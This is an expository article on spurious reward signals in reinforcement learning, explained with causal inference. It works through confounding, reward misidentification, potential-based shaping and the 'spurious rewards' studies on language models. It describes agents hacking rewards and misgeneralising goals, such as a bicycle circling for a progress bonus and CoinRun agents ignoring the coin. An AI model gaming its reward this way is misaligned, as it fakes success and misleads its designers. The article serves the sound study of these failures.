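# Spurious reward signals in reward shaping and inverse reinforcement learning, and what causal grounding would require

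## Rewards, inferred rewards and causal models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called the reward. Designers often write the reward, which defines what counts as doing well, by hand. If it comes too rarely for the agent to learn from, they add rewards for signs of progress, which is called reward shaping. When nobody can write the reward down, a program can infer it from human behaviour or judgements. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers it from the behaviour of someone who already does the task well. Other methods infer it from people's choices between two samples of behaviour.

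These methods can all attach reward to something that merely accompanied success in the past. An agent that optimises such a reward may then produce that thing without succeeding. One diagnosis is that the methods lack causal grounding, meaning that they learn what occurs together in the data without establishing what causes what. Judging that diagnosis requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and from the study of cause and effect.

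### The agent and its reward

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Sutton and Barto (2018) describe in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. For example, a robot might make deliveries in a corridor of four squares, with the delivery desk on square 4. The *state* describes the robot's situation at a given moment, which here is the number of its square. At each step the robot picks an *action*, left or right. The *transition dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and the action. If the floor is slippery, "right" might move the robot one square on with probability 0.8 and leave it in place with probability 0.2. The *reward* is a number the robot receives at each step. It is 1 when the robot reaches the desk, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise.

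A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always go right" is a policy. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones marked down by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that gets from square 1 to the desk in three moves has a return of 0.9² = 0.81, and a single slip on the way cuts this to 0.9³, about 0.73. Slips are random, so the same policy can produce different returns. The *value function* of a policy gives the average return, called the expected return, for each starting state. For "always go right", it is about 0.75 on square 1, 0.86 on square 2 and 0.98 on square 3.

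The value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This relation, the Bellman equation, lets us calculate the values by working back from the desk. On square 3 it gives v = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × v, so v = 0.8 / 0.82. An *optimal* policy has the highest expected return of any policy, and in this corridor "always go right" is optimal.

"Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. If the desk clerk rewards the robot only when it has a parcel on board, the state must include whether the parcel is there as well as the number of the square. This condition is easy to meet in an invented corridor but much harder to meet with records of people at work, because people act on things that nobody wrote down.

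### Shaped and inferred rewards

Reward shaping adds a second reward, based on the designer's idea of progress, to the task's own reward. A robot that starts by moving at random seldom finds the desk, so it learns little, but a bonus of 0.1 for each square closer gives it feedback at every step. The agent maximises the sum of the two rewards. Sutton and Barto therefore advise designers to reward a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them and lose the game. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) assigned a number to each state and proved that using the differences between these numbers as shaping rewards never changes which policies are optimal.

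IRL works in the opposite direction, from behaviour to reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Its input is a set of demonstrations, which record the states a demonstrator passed through and the actions the demonstrator chose. Behaviour cloning, a simpler relative, uses the same records to learn a policy that copies the demonstrator. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual IRL method as writing the reward with adjustable parameters and searching for the values that best explain what the expert did.

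To explain behaviour by a reward, the program also needs an assumption about how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes IRL as inverting a model of the expert's planning. Some algorithms assume that the demonstrator always acts optimally, while others assume a "Boltzmann-rational" demonstrator, whose probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with how good it is, so small mistakes are more likely than large ones. Even with unlimited demonstrations, several reward functions may fit the behaviour equally well.

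Learning from comparisons takes in pairs of behaviours, each with a note of which one a person preferred, and gives out a reward model, a function that assigns every behaviour a score. The behaviours may be two stretches of a robot's movement or two answers from a chatbot. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) credits to Bradley and Terry's work of 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two items, then

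P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two scores are equal, A is chosen with probability 0.5. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. For stretches of behaviour in an MDP, Skalse and colleagues replace r in the formula with the return G and include a factor that sets how noisy the choices are.

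The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, and a score has no meaning by itself. The model also assumes that one number captures what people like about an item, that preferences are never circular, and that it makes no difference who judges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that real data often break these assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy and recommends checking the behaviour it leads to as well as its accuracy on comparisons not used in training.

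IRL and learning from comparisons both produce a *learned reward*, a reward function estimated from data. The *intended reward* is the function that expresses what the designer or demonstrator wants. The two may agree on every case in the data but differ elsewhere, and causal concepts help describe when this happens.

### Variables, mechanisms and hidden causes

A structural causal model describes how a set of data came about. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives it four parts: the variables inside the model; background variables from outside it, which the learner does not see; a mechanism for each inside variable, which is a function that sets its value from other inside variables and background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. All the randomness in the model comes from the background variables,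 and once their values are set, the mechanisms determine the values of the inside variables.

Every such model implies a diagram with a node for each inside variable and an arrow from V to W wherever V appears in the mechanism of W. A dashed double-headed arrow joins two variables whose mechanisms depend on the same hidden noise or on correlated noises. The diagram shows which variables depend on which, but omits the formulas, which are often unknown.

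An MDP fits into this scheme, with states, actions and rewards as the variables. The standard MDP does not specify how actions are chosen, because the agent decides that. In a causal model of recorded data, actions also have a mechanism, which is the habits of the physician, driver or courier who was acting at the time.

A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables. For example, car accidents are more common on days when more people carry umbrellas, because rain leads people to carry umbrellas and makes the roads slippery. Banning umbrellas would not prevent the accidents. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) uses the word only for a common cause that is missing from the data. These confounders are the troublesome ones, since a learner with weather records could account for rain by comparing rainy days only with other rainy days.

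A *collider* is a common effect of two or more variables. Suppose a restaurant stays in business if it has good food or a good location, and the two are unrelated across all restaurants ever opened. Among the restaurants that survive, they will be negatively related, because one with dull food probably has a good location. Looking only at survivors creates this association, and keeping only successful demonstrations in a data set can do the same for any two things that each helped towards success.

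A *backdoor path* from X to Y is a route through the diagram that starts with an arrow pointing into X. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) gives the example of hospital data in which intensive care patients die more often than other patients. Part of this association may be an effect of the treatment, but part comes through a backdoor path, because severe illness both puts people into intensive care and kills them. To isolate the treatment's effect, an analyst can compare patients who were equally ill. The general rule, called the backdoor criterion, requires a set of variables that blocks every backdoor path and includes nothing that X affects. Holding a common cause fixed blocks a path. A collider already blocks its path, and holding it fixed opens that path, so adjusting for every available variable can make the estimate worse.

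### Seeing, doing and imagining

Causal models can express the difference between observing a variable and setting it. P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases in which X happened to be x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets X to x. To compute the second, one replaces the mechanism that determines X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism and the distribution of the background variables unchanged.

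Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, work through a clinic in which the two quantities rank a pair of treatments in opposite orders. Patients' ages, which the learner cannot see, run evenly from 0 for the youngest to 1 for the oldest. Physicians give treatment 0 to the patients aged 0.8 and over, and treatment 1 to everyone else. Under treatment 0 a patient recovers if aged below 0.4. Treatment 1 is a little worse, and the limit drops by an amount that Park and Lee leave open. With a drop of 0.1, the limit is 0.3 and the recovery rates are these:

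| Treatment | Seen: P(recovery given x) | Done: P(recovery given do(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.30 |

In the records, nobody recovers on treatment 0, because it goes only to people too old to recover on either treatment. Treatment 1 goes to the younger 80%, of whom 37.5% (0.3 / 0.8) recover. The right-hand column shows what the recovery rates would be if the clinic gave everyone the same treatment. A program that used the recorded recovery rate as its reward for choosing a treatment would prescribe treatment 1 to everyone, and 30 in 100 patients would recover when 40 could have.

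Age is the confounder here, but recording it would not solve the clinic's problem. No patient under 0.8 ever received treatment 0, so the young patients on treatment 1 cannot be compared with anyone of the same age. Adjusting for age requires each treatment to have some chance of occurring at every age, a condition Zeng and colleagues list as positivity.

More records of the same kind would not help either. A second clinic would produce records with the same proportions if its physicians assigned treatment 1 to a random 80% of patients, 37.5% of those patients recovered, and nobody recovered on treatment 0. At that clinic, treatment 1 would actually be the better choice. To tell the two clinics apart, one must know how their physicians chose treatments.

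The gap also appears in tasks that unfold over time. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a shop whose manager decides each day whether to order stock. Unrecorded handling errors affect both the order and the day's profit. The manager's expected profit is 0.1 a day, while a rule that sets the order from the stock level alone has an expected profit of 0.82. With γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are 1 for the manager and 8.2 for the rule. Yet the equations of this toy model imply that the recorded profit averages 0.1 for every combination of stock level and order. A reward function fitted to those records would be flat, so an agent would have no reason to prefer the better rule. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the usual description of an MDP, a set of transition probabilities and a reward function, covers either what an observer would see or what an agent's actions would do, and the two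 differ in this shop.

Seeing and doing are the lower two levels of a hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) credits the division into seeing, doing and imagining to Pearl and Mackenzie's work of 2018. A headache serves to illustrate it, as it does for the upper two levels in Park and Lee:

| Level | Quantity | Question |
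|---|---|---|
| Seeing | P(y given x) | Do people who have taken aspirin tend to be free of headache? |
| Doing | P(y given do(x)) | Would taking an aspirin now cure this headache? |
| Imagining | P(y_x given x′, y′) | The headache has gone; would it have gone without the aspirin? |

In the last row, y_x is the outcome that would have occurred if X had been x, in a case where X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) observes that questions about doing usually concern the future, while those about imagining concern something that has already happened. In Park and Lee's clinic, one can ask what fraction of the patients who failed to recover on treatment 1 would have recovered on treatment 0. These patients are aged between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below 0.4 would have recovered on treatment 0, so the answer is one in five. A randomised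 trial could not have given this answer. It would find recovery rates of 0.4 and 0.3, but the rates could be the same if the two treatments helped quite different people, and the answer would then be different.

Each level of the causal hierarchy contains the one below it, but according to *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), a question at one level cannot in general be reduced to the level below. Inferring the effect of an action from observational data requires an assumption about mechanisms, which must come from outside the data.

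An agent that optimises a reward is on the second level. It chooses an action because the reward is high there, which breaks any link between the action and the circumstances in which people used to take it. But the reward often comes from first-level data, such as logged outcomes, a demonstrator's recorded behaviour or judgements on finished samples. Trial and error alone does not fix this, because the agent learns where its actions lead but still scores the results with the reward it was given. When does a reward drawn from observational data still lead to the intended result once an agent acts on it, and what would a designer have to know or test to be sure?

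## What makes a reward signal spurious

A reward estimated from past records can mislead an agent if it depends on a spurious feature. A feature is spurious if it predicts the intended reward in the data, but changing it alone would not change the intended reward. The features that the intended reward does depend on are its drivers. For the delivery robot, the driver is arrival at the desk. If a lamp above the desk was lit during every successful recorded run and dark during every failure, the lamp would be a spurious feature, because switching it on would not bring the robot to the desk.

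### Prediction without contribution

Write R for the intended reward, Z for the feature, and W for everything else on which R could depend. Z is spurious when two conditions hold:

1. In the data, the distribution of R given Z = z differs between at least two values of z.
2. Under do(Z = z, W = w), R is the same for every z, whatever w is.

The first condition is observational and the second interventional. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) credits this notion of spurious correlation to Simon's 1954 work and sums it up as "informativeness despite counterfactual invariance". By contrast, the correlation between the word "delicious" and a review's positive sentiment is not spurious, because the word contributes to that sentiment. The correlation would break down only if the word changed its meaning.

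*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) expresses the idea as the probability that adding a feature to pictures that lack both the feature and the label "dog" would change the label. Adding a dog's face would change it, but adding grass would not, even if most dogs in the data stand on grass. The same test works for a reward, but it is counterfactual, so the records do not contain the answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) notes that a person must at least read through the altered examples, which is expensive. Altering one thing at a time is also hard, since adding a hundred words to a text usually adds some information too.

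Statistical checks are easier to run but weaker. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) uses the example of a program that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, whose output should stay the same when an actor's name is changed. This kind of invariance implies that certain variables are independent in the data. But the independence can hold even when the output changes with the name, and it doesn't limit how much the output changes. For almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those whose inputs do not causally depend on the changed feature.

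All these tests need a target variable. Besides the intended reward and the learned reward, the target could be the label or score that stands in for the intended reward in the data, such as a rater's choice between two answers. Suppose a designer asks raters to pick the more accurate answer, and they tend to pick the longer one. Padding an answer with repetition leaves its accuracy unchanged but makes raters more likely to choose it, so length is spurious for the intended reward and a real cause of the label. A learned reward that increases with length predicts the raters' choices correctly, and an experiment that varied length and recorded those choices would confirm that length affects them. Interventions reveal what causes the variable being measured, which here is the label rather than the intended reward.

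### A perfect fit that buys the wrong thing

Suppose that the intended reward of a purchase is x, the number of units of one good, and that the records also list z, the number of units of another. In every record, z equals x. A program fits a learned reward of the form ax + bz. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, and a common way to choose among them is to minimise a² + b². This gives 0.5x + 0.5z, which has no error on the training records or on test records from the same source.

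Now an agent with a budget of 10 optimises this reward. A unit of x costs 2 and a unit of z costs 1.

| Purchase | Learned reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of z | 5 | 0 |
| 5 units of x | 2.5 | 5 |

The learned reward rises by 0.5 for each unit of budget the agent spends on z, and by 0.25 for each unit it spends on x. The agent therefore spends its whole budget on z, which gives the highest possible learned reward and the lowest possible intended one. The designer could not have detected this from the test records, because none had a large z and a small x until the agent produced one. This is a case of reward misidentification, where a learned reward predicts held-out data well but leads to poor behaviour when an agent optimises it. Tien and colleagues found the same pattern in rewards learned for simulated robots.

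The harm depends on the prices as well as the weights. At these prices, the agent buys z whenever b is more than half of a, that is, when b exceeds 1/3. If z cost 3, the agent would buy only x under the same learned reward, and the mistake would stay hidden. Adding any number of records with z equal to x would not change the fit, but a single record with x = 0, z = 1 and a reward of 0 would force b to 0.

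### Where the correlations come from

A reward signal can be spurious because a common cause links it to the desired outcome. For example, experience may lead couriers both to deliver on time and to use the service lift, so that a learned reward function assigns reward to using the lift. Such correlations can easily arise in data pooled from demonstrators with different skills and habits.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) lists selection effects, alongside common causes, as a source of spurious correlation. Suppose half of all answers to a question are accurate, half are polite, and the two traits are unrelated. A moderator deletes the answers that are neither. Half of the remaining polite answers are accurate, but all of the remaining rude ones are. If the intended reward is accuracy, a reward fitted to what is left would favor rude answers. To correct this, the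 learner needs the deleted answers, or at least the moderator's rule.

With narrow coverage, two things go together without any such mechanism, because nobody varied them separately, as with x and z. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse searching mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" then call for almost the same behaviour during training.

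A feature can also be spurious because it is an effect of the outcome. If a clerk stamps a receipt after every delivery, the stamp predicts delivery perfectly because delivery causes it. An agent rewarded for stamped receipts can forge the stamp instead of delivering. Adjusting for confounders would not help, because no hidden variable is involved. The order of events would show that the stamp does not cause delivery, but a learned reward that scores a finished record receives both as input at once.

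### Reward hacking, noise and goal misgeneralisation

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Buying ten units of z is reward hacking through a spurious feature. An agent can also hack a reward through a software bug that does not show up in any data. A spurious feature is a fault in the reward, present before any agent optimises it, so a learned reward can contain one that no agent exploits, as when z is expensive.

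Noise is a different fault from a spurious correlation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a random reward as a coin toss independent of both the question and the answer. Such a reward does not favour any feature. Random errors in labels tend to average out as data accumulate, whereas more data of the same kind only make the estimate of a spurious correlation more precise. Chen and colleagues use "spurious" more broadly, for any feedback misaligned with the true reward, with the coin toss as their standard example.

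In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns to pursue something correlated with the reward, even though the reward is correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent in a grid world where collecting an apple gives a reward of 1, colliding with a monster gives −1, and collecting a shield gives nothing but protects against monsters. Training runs lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields made sense. In test runs of 200 steps, the agent often created a new situation by destroying all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on runs of 200.

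### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). It uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the run. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the far right next to a wall, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place.

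The agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. In training, moving right had always led to the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn than seeking the coin. The reward function was correct, but it had always given the two goals the same score in training.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the program that estimates future reward. Over 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic had learned a different correlate of reward (the wall) from the policy trained with it (the direction).

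Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. These levels play the same role as the record with x = 0 and z = 1 in the shopping example. The share needed varies between games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze games, varying the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one from 0.001% to 10%. In two of the games, agents trained in the ordinary way pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%, while in the third about 1% was enough.

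Training can produce a policy with the wrong goal when only a small share of levels separates the two goals. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a fraction α of training levels separates the goals, a policy that pursues the wrong one loses at most 1 on each of those levels, so its average return is at most α below the best. Training that stops within ε of the best average can produce this policy if α is no larger than ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested methods that choose levels by regret, the gap between what the agent earned on a level and what it could have earned. These methods find the rare levels that separate the goals and replay them often. They all succeeded in the cheese-in-the-corner game when 1% of levels separated the goals. In a game of keys and chests, however, one did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of the achievable reward were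 poor. The approach also assumes a reliable reward on the levels that separate the goals. Langosco and colleagues had one because they wrote the reward by hand, but a reward learned from narrow data may be wrong on those levels.

It is hard to predict which correlate an agent will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it mostly followed colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents on coloured shapes, either on one goal or on two in succession, and found that shape generally mattered more than colour. Their agents also kept valuing features of the first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the new feature much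 less than they otherwise would have. A correlate that an agent learns early can therefore make it harder for the agent to learn the right feature later.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to resolve the ambiguity without any rewards from the new levels. Their program, ACE, explored 50 levels with displaced coins and compared the images it recorded with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at a typical image for each and chose the coin, and the agent then trained on the new levels with that reward. A "prudent" version had no human help and maximised the average of the two candidates.

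| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70% |

The first two rows and the last come from tests on 50,000 levels. The first two show how easily success rates can mislead. The standard agent gets the coin in most levels because the coin often lies on its way. It beats a program that ignores all input by 3.63 percentage points, and Armstrong and colleagues think this may be because it is better at avoiding monsters and holes. They also saw it jump endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind the agent.

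The human choice raised the rate by about six points over the prudent version. This fits the shopping example, where one well-chosen case resolves an ambiguity in the rest of the data. The comparison with the standard agent is harder to interpret, because ACE also explored and trained on the new kind of level. The algorithm is proprietary and the paper covers only this game, so it is hard to tell how well the method would find the right candidates when more than two are plausible.

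### "Spurious rewards" that improved language models

The phrase "spurious rewards" has a second use, from work on language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this check with worse ones and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test.

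| The reward is 1 when | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 |
| The answer matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| The response contains a non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

Only some of these rewards are spurious in the sense defined above. The reward for boxing an answer is clearly spurious if boxed answers are more often correct, because putting a box around a wrong answer does not correct it. The coin-toss reward is not spurious in this sense, because a coin toss predicts nothing and so contains no feature that an agent could pursue in place of correctness. It is puzzling that training on it helps at all.

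Shao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's existing behavior. In 65% of its responses, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training with any of the faulty rewards raised the share of responses containing code to around 90% or more. Simply making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the faulty rewards or got worse.

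This does not explain how random rewards could strengthen a habit. The training algorithm samples several answers and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. When rewards are random, these changes should cancel out. But the algorithm also limits, or "clips", the factor by which one update can raise a probability. With a limit of 20%, a word with probability 0.5 can rise by 0.1, but a word with probability 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Shao and colleagues argued that clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to do. In their runs without clipping, the steady gain disappeared, though some of these runs improved or declined by chance. The revised version of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, attributes such gains to clipping and states that they do not reflect a real improvement in capability.

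Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a test published after the model, its rate was zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from measuring the baseline in the official chat format. The model did far better without that format even before training, and training mostly brought it up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several such papers, and argue that training should at least beat a prompt with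 a few worked examples, which requires no training.

Memorised problems cannot explain all the gains from random rewards. Chen and colleagues calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to serve as a learning signal, and they also found gains in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that such rewards helped a Llama model on only two tasks. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that the starting model matters in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained two versions of the same OLMo model on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. One version was saved shortly before the model began a phase of training on more selective data, and the other shortly after. When the earlier version had written the answers,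 the mean gains on synthetic arithmetic problems were 0.6 points for the earlier version and 4.5 for the later one. When the later version had written them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Individual runs varied enormously, and in the best one the later version's score rose from 13.5% to 80%.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty checks, considers clipping, memorised problems and model strength as explanations for the rise in test scores. It leaves the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping. In each account, much of the rise depends on what the model could already do, so higher test scores after training are poor evidence that the reward tracked the intended one.

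### When the feature is a means to the goal

Distance to the goal is a hard case for the definition. Moving the delivery robot from square 1 to square 3 raises its expected return from about 0.75 to 0.98, so being close to the desk helps cause success. But nobody wants the robot near the desk for its own sake, and a robot that stayed on square 3 forever would deliver nothing.

Whether distance to the desk counts as spurious depends on what is held fixed. Condition 2 holds fixed everything else the intended reward could depend on, including whether and when the robot arrives. The robot's earlier positions then make no difference to that reward, so distance counts as spurious. If we instead move the robot closer and let the rest of the run unfold, success becomes more likely, so distance counts as a cause. The first test concerns the reward itself, while the second concerns the return that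 follows. A designer needs the first test, because a designer who used only the second would approve a reward for standing near the desk.

Rewarding a useful means can stop an agent from pursuing the goal, even though the means lies on the route a person would take. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) demonstrates this with a three-state task. The agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through a means with reward −1, reaches the goal with a large reward, and returns to the common state. It can also choose to stay at the means. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and yields 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward is correct everywhere except at the means, where it is 1 instead of −1, cycling yields 21 per 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, but staying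 at the means yields 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its intended reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

Learning from comparisons can produce this error. Someone comparing two short clips may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but the usual fitting method assumes that the choice reflects only the rewards inside the clips. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single steps from the same state in this forward-looking way, and the comparisons link all the states, the reward learned from unlimited data equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state task, when the wait is long, an agent that optimises this reward gets the worst result even if M is only slightly above 1. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the goal is hard to revisit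 and the agent can easily linger in a state that leads towards it but gives no reward, though they prove this only for the small example.

An agent can make the same mistake with a correct reward. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, keys open chests and only opened chests earn a reward. Agents trained where chests were plentiful and keys scarce went out of their way to collect every key when keys were plentiful, even though half the keys were useless. When designers deliberately reward a means to a goal, such as progress towards it, the form of the reward matters. A simulated cyclist given a bonus for progress towards a goal learned to ride in circles.

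## Hand-made shaping rewards and the potential-based guarantee

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the experiment that produced the cyclist that rode in circles. The program had to learn two skills at once, keeping a simulated bicycle upright and riding it to a particular place. An untrained program keeps falling over and seldom gets there by chance, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle then circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned the reward for about half of each circle, while it was approaching the goal, and was not penalised for the other half.

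*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, in which Ng, Harada and Russell set out a remedy, also discusses a soccer robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

Approaching the goal and touching the ball are means to an end, like the delivery robot's closeness to the desk. Each agent found a way to repeat the rewarded behavior without ever completing its task.

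### The arithmetic of a loop

In a simple example, four positions lie in a row, with the goal just beyond the last. Each move between positions gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions. The designer could also subtract 3 for each backward move.

| Move | Task reward alone | With a bonus for approach | With a bonus for approach and a charge for retreat |
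|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the bonus alone, every round trip earns 1, so by repeating the trip forever the agent can earn more than the single prize of 100. Adding the penalty for stepping back brings the total reward for a round trip to −2, as in the original task, and the agent still gets +2 for each step forward.

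### Why potential differences cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell generalised this bookkeeping. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state. In the row of positions, the potentials could be 0, 3, 6 and 9. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. The theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* states that every policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and the reverse. It holds for any potential function, however badly chosen.

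To see why, add up the shaping rewards along a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting later ones as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. After T steps the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the run ends at step T and the potential is zero there, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of a run that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀΦ(s_T) then goes to zero as T grows. The agent cannot change its starting state, so the shaping rewards add the same amount to its return under every policy, and the ranking of policies stays the same. This also holds when transitions are random, because the terms cancel within each run.

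Ng, Harada and Russell proved the result in a different way. They took the Bellman equation for the best achievable values in the original task, subtracted Φ(s) from both sides, and rearranged it into the Bellman equation for the shaped task. The value of each state in the shaped task is its original value minus its potential. This relation holds for every policy, so a policy whose expected return is 0.1 below the best in the shaped task is also 0.1 below the best in the original. This matters because training rarely finds an exact optimum.

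The same invariance also causes trouble for IRL, because behaviour cannot reveal whether the demonstrator's reward contains a potential term.

### Standing still for a reward

Some potential functions seem to recreate the bicycle's problem. Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so that it rises as the agent gets closer, and let γ be 0.99. An agent 100 steps away receives these shaping rewards for its next move:

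| Move | Calculation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| One step closer | 0.99 × (−99) + 100 | 1.99 |
| Standing still | 0.99 × (−100) + 100 | 1.00 |
| One step further away | 0.99 × (−101) + 100 | 0.01 |

The agent receives a shaping reward of 1 per step for doing nothing, and a small positive reward even for a step in the wrong direction. If it does nothing forever, the discounted sum of these rewards is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent that walks straight to the goal receives more per step but stops receiving rewards when it arrives, and by the cancellation above its discounted total is −Φ(s₀), which is also 100. The shaping rewards therefore favour neither plan, and the choice between them depends only on the task reward.

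Suppose the agent gets a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which it does on the hundredth move. Discounting reduces this reward to 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, so walking to the goal is worth 100.37 and standing still is worth 100. The difference is less than half a per cent. The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but a learner with rough estimates of these totals could easily get the comparison wrong.

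### Other bonuses depend on the task

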